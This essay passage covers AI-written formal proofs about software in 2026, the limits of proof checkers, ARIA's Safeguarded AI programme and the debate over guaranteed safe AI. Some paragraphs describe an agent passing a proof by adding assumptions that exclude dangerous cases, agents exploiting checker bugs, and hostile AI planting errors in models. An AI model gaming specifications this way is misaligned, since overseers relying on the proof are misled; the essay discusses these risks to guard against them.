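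Reusing the tests saved people from writing 239 specifications, but it also limited what the theorems guarantee. An image library that turned every photograph black without crashing would satisfy its theorem, just as a car that never moves satisfies the stop-sign specification. A theorem guarantees more if the entry point contains a stronger assertion. For example, if the entry point compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, proving that the assertion never fails proves that compression loses no data.

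The guarantees also apply only to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, where the compiler produces different machine code and a library may use different hand-written routines. A proof about the RISC-V version rules out many mistakes in the shared source code, but it doesn't cover the version on an ordinary laptop. Similarly, the water-tank alarm worked with 32-bit numbers but failed with 16-bit ones.

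### Proofs for more common processors

A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof about x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a project that began in mid-September and combined leading AI models with human experts. The team used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to model an x86 processor running Linux and to prove a security property of a complete program in that model. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

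Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use for basic tasks. Anthropic's proofs used musl, a smaller alternative. Before a plain C program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. To compare two pieces of text during this startup, musl uses 14 instructions with four branches, while glibc, on the processor that Zellic modelled, uses a highly optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

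Leip lists several of the theorem's assumptions. The processor must match the one in the developers' test system, Linux must not refuse the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its own code, although it limits what the program may do before then. A pump controller that crashed every time it started could satisfy such a theorem, so an engineer would need to prove separately that the program starts.

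In November, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the main software library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs show, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. They apply to the unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

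The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. If the checker works, nobody has to read the proof, but people do have to trust the specifications and model, where a mistake would do the most damage. Reviewing them at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is manageable.

### Does anyone have to trust the AI?

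In principle, an AI that writes proofs does not need to be reliable, because a separate program checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a British funding call on AI and formal methods: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that if the AI invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. He considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, because the checker is a small program that is itself verified.

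A bug found in 2026 shows why "virtually" is needed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem took 13 million lines. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since written a fix. The bug doesn't show that any of the large proofs is wrong, but an AI agent that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to run into such a flaw than a mathematician trying to understand the theorem. Engineers can reduce the risk by running the finished proof through a second checker that different people wrote.

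Bugs can also be in the software underneath the proved program. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow (a write beyond the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs. The bug studies of earlier proved systems also found most faults in the code around the proof. AI makes it practical to address this thoroughly with proofs about the final machine code, like those from Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind. These proofs don't rely on the compiler, and they can include support code that a proof about the source program would leave unchecked.

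A checker gives no protection against a wrong specification. Suppose an agent has to prove that a car never hits an obstacle, and it may edit the assumptions. The easiest way to succeed is to add an assumption that excludes the dangerous runs, as in the faulty car controllers that KeYmaera X proved safe. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a program that searches for any accepted proof will tend to find the easiest one. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having one agent write the specification under human guidance and other agents write the proof, which counts only if it matches the approved specification.

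### Where the work goes

When proofs take little effort to produce, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a Claude model to describe a piece of the company's software in Lean and look for faults. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct. They say the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models, assumptions and the choice of what to leave out.

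Some software has an unusually clear specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project to verify the software that runs large language models for many customers at once. A language model computes its next word fragment as a well-defined mathematical function of its parameters and the preceding text, so engineers can write down exactly what the software should compute. The software is correct if it computes that function, even when the model gives bad advice. A neural network meant to detect pedestrians in camera images is also a well-defined function. An AI could prove that a chip computes it correctly, but the proof would not show whether the network detects pedestrians.

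Automating proofs can save a project at most the work that the proofs would have taken. For seL4, that was about nine-tenths of the total. Suppose that assuring a car's emergency brake takes ten person-years, with four for the proof and six for modelling, track tests and reviews. If the proof took no human effort, the project would still take six person-years.

Making proofs easier to produce could even increase the work of supporting their assumptions. The papers that Li and colleagues surveyed contained about four assumptions each on average. At that rate, a manufacturer that used AI to prove 1,000 theorems about its machines might have around 4,000 assumptions to support. Many would be the same, and AI could help to sort them, but some would still require physical measurements, for example on a cold, wet track.

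### What cheap proofs could do for a physical machine

The proofs from Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind are all about software, and none needs a differential equation. But the same method, in which an AI searches for a proof and a small program checks it, also suits proofs about motion. The hard step in those proofs is often finding an invariant.

Take the car with an obstacle ahead, and suppose its brakes do nothing for the first r seconds after the command. The old invariant, a gap of at least v²/2b, no longer works, because the car keeps rolling at speed v while the pressure builds up. An AI might propose this replacement, where s is the time since the command:

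gap ≥ v·(r − s) + v²/2b.

While the car waits for its brakes, v is constant and s grows by one second per second, so the right side shrinks at the rate v. The gap shrinks at the same rate, so the condition stays true. Once s reaches r, the condition reduces to the old invariant, which the earlier proof covers. Finding the formula takes some thought, but checking it takes a few lines and doesn't depend on where the formula came from.

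At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and r = 0.2 s, the car must give the command to brake at least 37.3 m from the obstacle. If cold brake fluid raises the delay to 0.4 s, the car travels 8 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 29.3 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·6·29.3) ≈ 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h. The AI could produce the new proof for r = 0.4 s in moments, but only after someone had measured the delay with cold fluid.

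Making proofs easier to write would still help engineers of physical machines. An AI could repair the proof after every change to the software or the model, so a company could update its product without relying on an outdated proof. Engineers could also use many narrow proofs instead of one broad one. For example, the scheme that Koopman and colleagues proposed needs a separate proof for each region of a car's operating conditions. Ten levels of grip, ten slopes and ten vehicle loads make 1,000 regions, far too many to prove by hand. The car would still have to recognise which region it was in.

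Undecidability and NP-completeness results apply to every algorithm, including AI. They concern the hardest cases, though, and an AI good at guessing invariants could settle many practical cases that today's tools leave open. It could also spare engineers some of the simplifications they make only to make a proof feasible, such as leaving out the delay in the brakes. This would make models more accurate wherever the missing physics is known and somebody has measured it.

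### A research programme changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, explains why the programme has changed since it began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only with proof that it is safe.

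The programme changed its plan for two reasons. AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning AI models into tools that AI agents use for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, for example through software that is harder to attack. Neither reason is a technical failure of the original idea, but the change leaves that idea without its planned demonstration.

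The new thesis starts with cybersecurity. Ammann, the programme's director, cites the urgency created by AI-assisted attacks and the record of HACMS, where proved software withstood professional attackers. Cyber-physical systems come later, as the tools mature. Possible applications include medical devices, car electronics, water treatment and power grid control. Some of these might use a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a model. Others might use a closed loop with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the proof would cover the combination.

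The programme also aims for a common mathematical language for such models, because a real machine combines software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks, and each has its own notation. For machines with neural controllers, Ammann expects that ordinary proofs may be infeasible and favours learned certificates like those Abate describes.

The thesis says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to understand and audit these. The programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions, odd cases and counterexamples, and tools that help people express what they want from a system. The thesis also notes that anyone who buys a proved component needs good reason to believe that the proof is about that product and not some other version.

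Specifications also contain choices that mathematics can't settle. One kind of specification considered in the programme limits the probability of harm relative to not using the system. Somebody has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to the risk may disagree with the people who pay for the machine. Ammann proposes research on how to involve those affected.

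How much AI can help remains an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, meaning how far it does what its users intend. A proof checker can reject a bad proof regardless of who wrote it, but no comparable program can reject a bad model of a road. If an AI also writes the model and the assumptions, an unreliable or hostile system could introduce errors there that the checker wouldn't detect.

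### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The programme grew out of a broader proposal. In Towards Guaranteed Safe AI (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Ammann, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that developers of powerful AI should aim for quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying only on tests. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
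- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can check.

For the braking car, the world model is the equation of motion with limits on braking, the specification is that the car never passes the obstacle, and the verifier is a tool like KeYmaera X. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in far less orderly settings. Critics, including some who like formal methods, doubt that it will work there.

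Andrew Dickson objects to the world model in his essay Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that no complete set of symbolic rules exists for chemistry, biology or the everyday physical world. He adds that the dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve systems far too complicated to model accurately, and that even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive a strong guarantee. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that physicists know the laws behind everyday matter extremely well, and that engineers can use ranges instead of exact values for what they don't know.

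The accidents and experiments described earlier support Dickson for some systems and Omohundro for others. Before the collision at Talerddig, the engineers lacked a usable figure for the grip on one stretch of rail on one evening, and knowing the laws of physics would not have supplied it, which supports Dickson. But many proofs don't require the accurate starting conditions that Dickson demands. The braking proof requires only a large enough gap, and one model of a brake on a test bench covered wet, dry and corroded discs by allowing a range of behaviour. Omohundro's reply is therefore convincing for parts that engineers can test on a bench. It is much less convincing for weather, and no comparable test exists for a virus spreading through a population.

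Another objection is about scale. The systems verified by 2024 were small, and chip makers had needed thousands of person-years of work on the correctness of processors, which is far easier to define than safety. Dickson saw a wide gap between these examples and what the proposal requires. Omohundro's answer is to design new machines with proof in mind instead of trying to verify existing ones. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed in 2023 that hardware and software come with proofs that they obey stated rules, and that hardware detect tampering.

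The evidence has changed most here since 2024. Sceptics in that discussion doubted that AI would help much with proofs until it surpassed people in general ability. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that they were too pessimistic about software. The proofs also go further than Omohundro's reply required, because the developers of Signal and the 123 libraries had not designed their code for them. The labour of proving things about software is now a weak argument against guaranteed safe AI.

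For physical machines, the evidence about design is older and more modest. The driverless metro in Paris and the simple emergency brake both support Omohundro's advice, but they are simple because their functions are limited. The metro runs only on tracks, and the brake only stops the car. A general-purpose robot in a family kitchen can't be limited in this way and remain general-purpose. AI-written proofs also don't help with the part of the robot that has to recognise a child, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a child.

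Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used testing tool called Hypothesis, doubts that conservative models, which allow for everything the world might do, can make the approach work. Such a model is safe to rely on, but it may allow for so much that the proof fails or the machine can do nothing useful. Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model, only one that includes everything the world can do, even if it includes more.

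Ammann is right about the logic, since every over-approximation works this way. Whether such a model stays useful depends on how quickly the allowances compound. If ten parts in a chain each have a bound 10% above their true worst case, and the errors multiply, the final bound is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the true worst case. With 30 parts, it is about 17 times. The braking examples also support Hatfield-Dodds, since a following distance that allows for ice is far too long for a dry road. Network Rail's engineers rejected assuming worst-case grip for the same reason.

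Probabilities partly address this problem, and the Safeguarded AI thesis relies on them. It distinguishes uncertainty with known odds from uncertainty with unknown odds, and calls for models that can represent both. Suppose that the chance of meeting ice on a winter trip is somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, and that an automated car crashes on one icy trip in 1,000. Its risk of crashing on ice is then between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ per winter trip. If the specified maximum is 10⁻⁵, the proof fails, because the chance of ice might be 2%.

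A specification that compares the car with a human driver can succeed with the same information. If the automated car crashes on one icy trip in 1,000 and people crash on one in 500, the car has half their risk from ice, however likely ice is. The probability of ice cancels out, so the model can stay conservative about the weather without making the result useless. The comparison still needs good evidence for both crash rates, and it assumes that automated cars and human drivers travel on the same icy days. If owners of automated cars travel more in bad weather because they trust the car, the probability of ice no longer cancels out.
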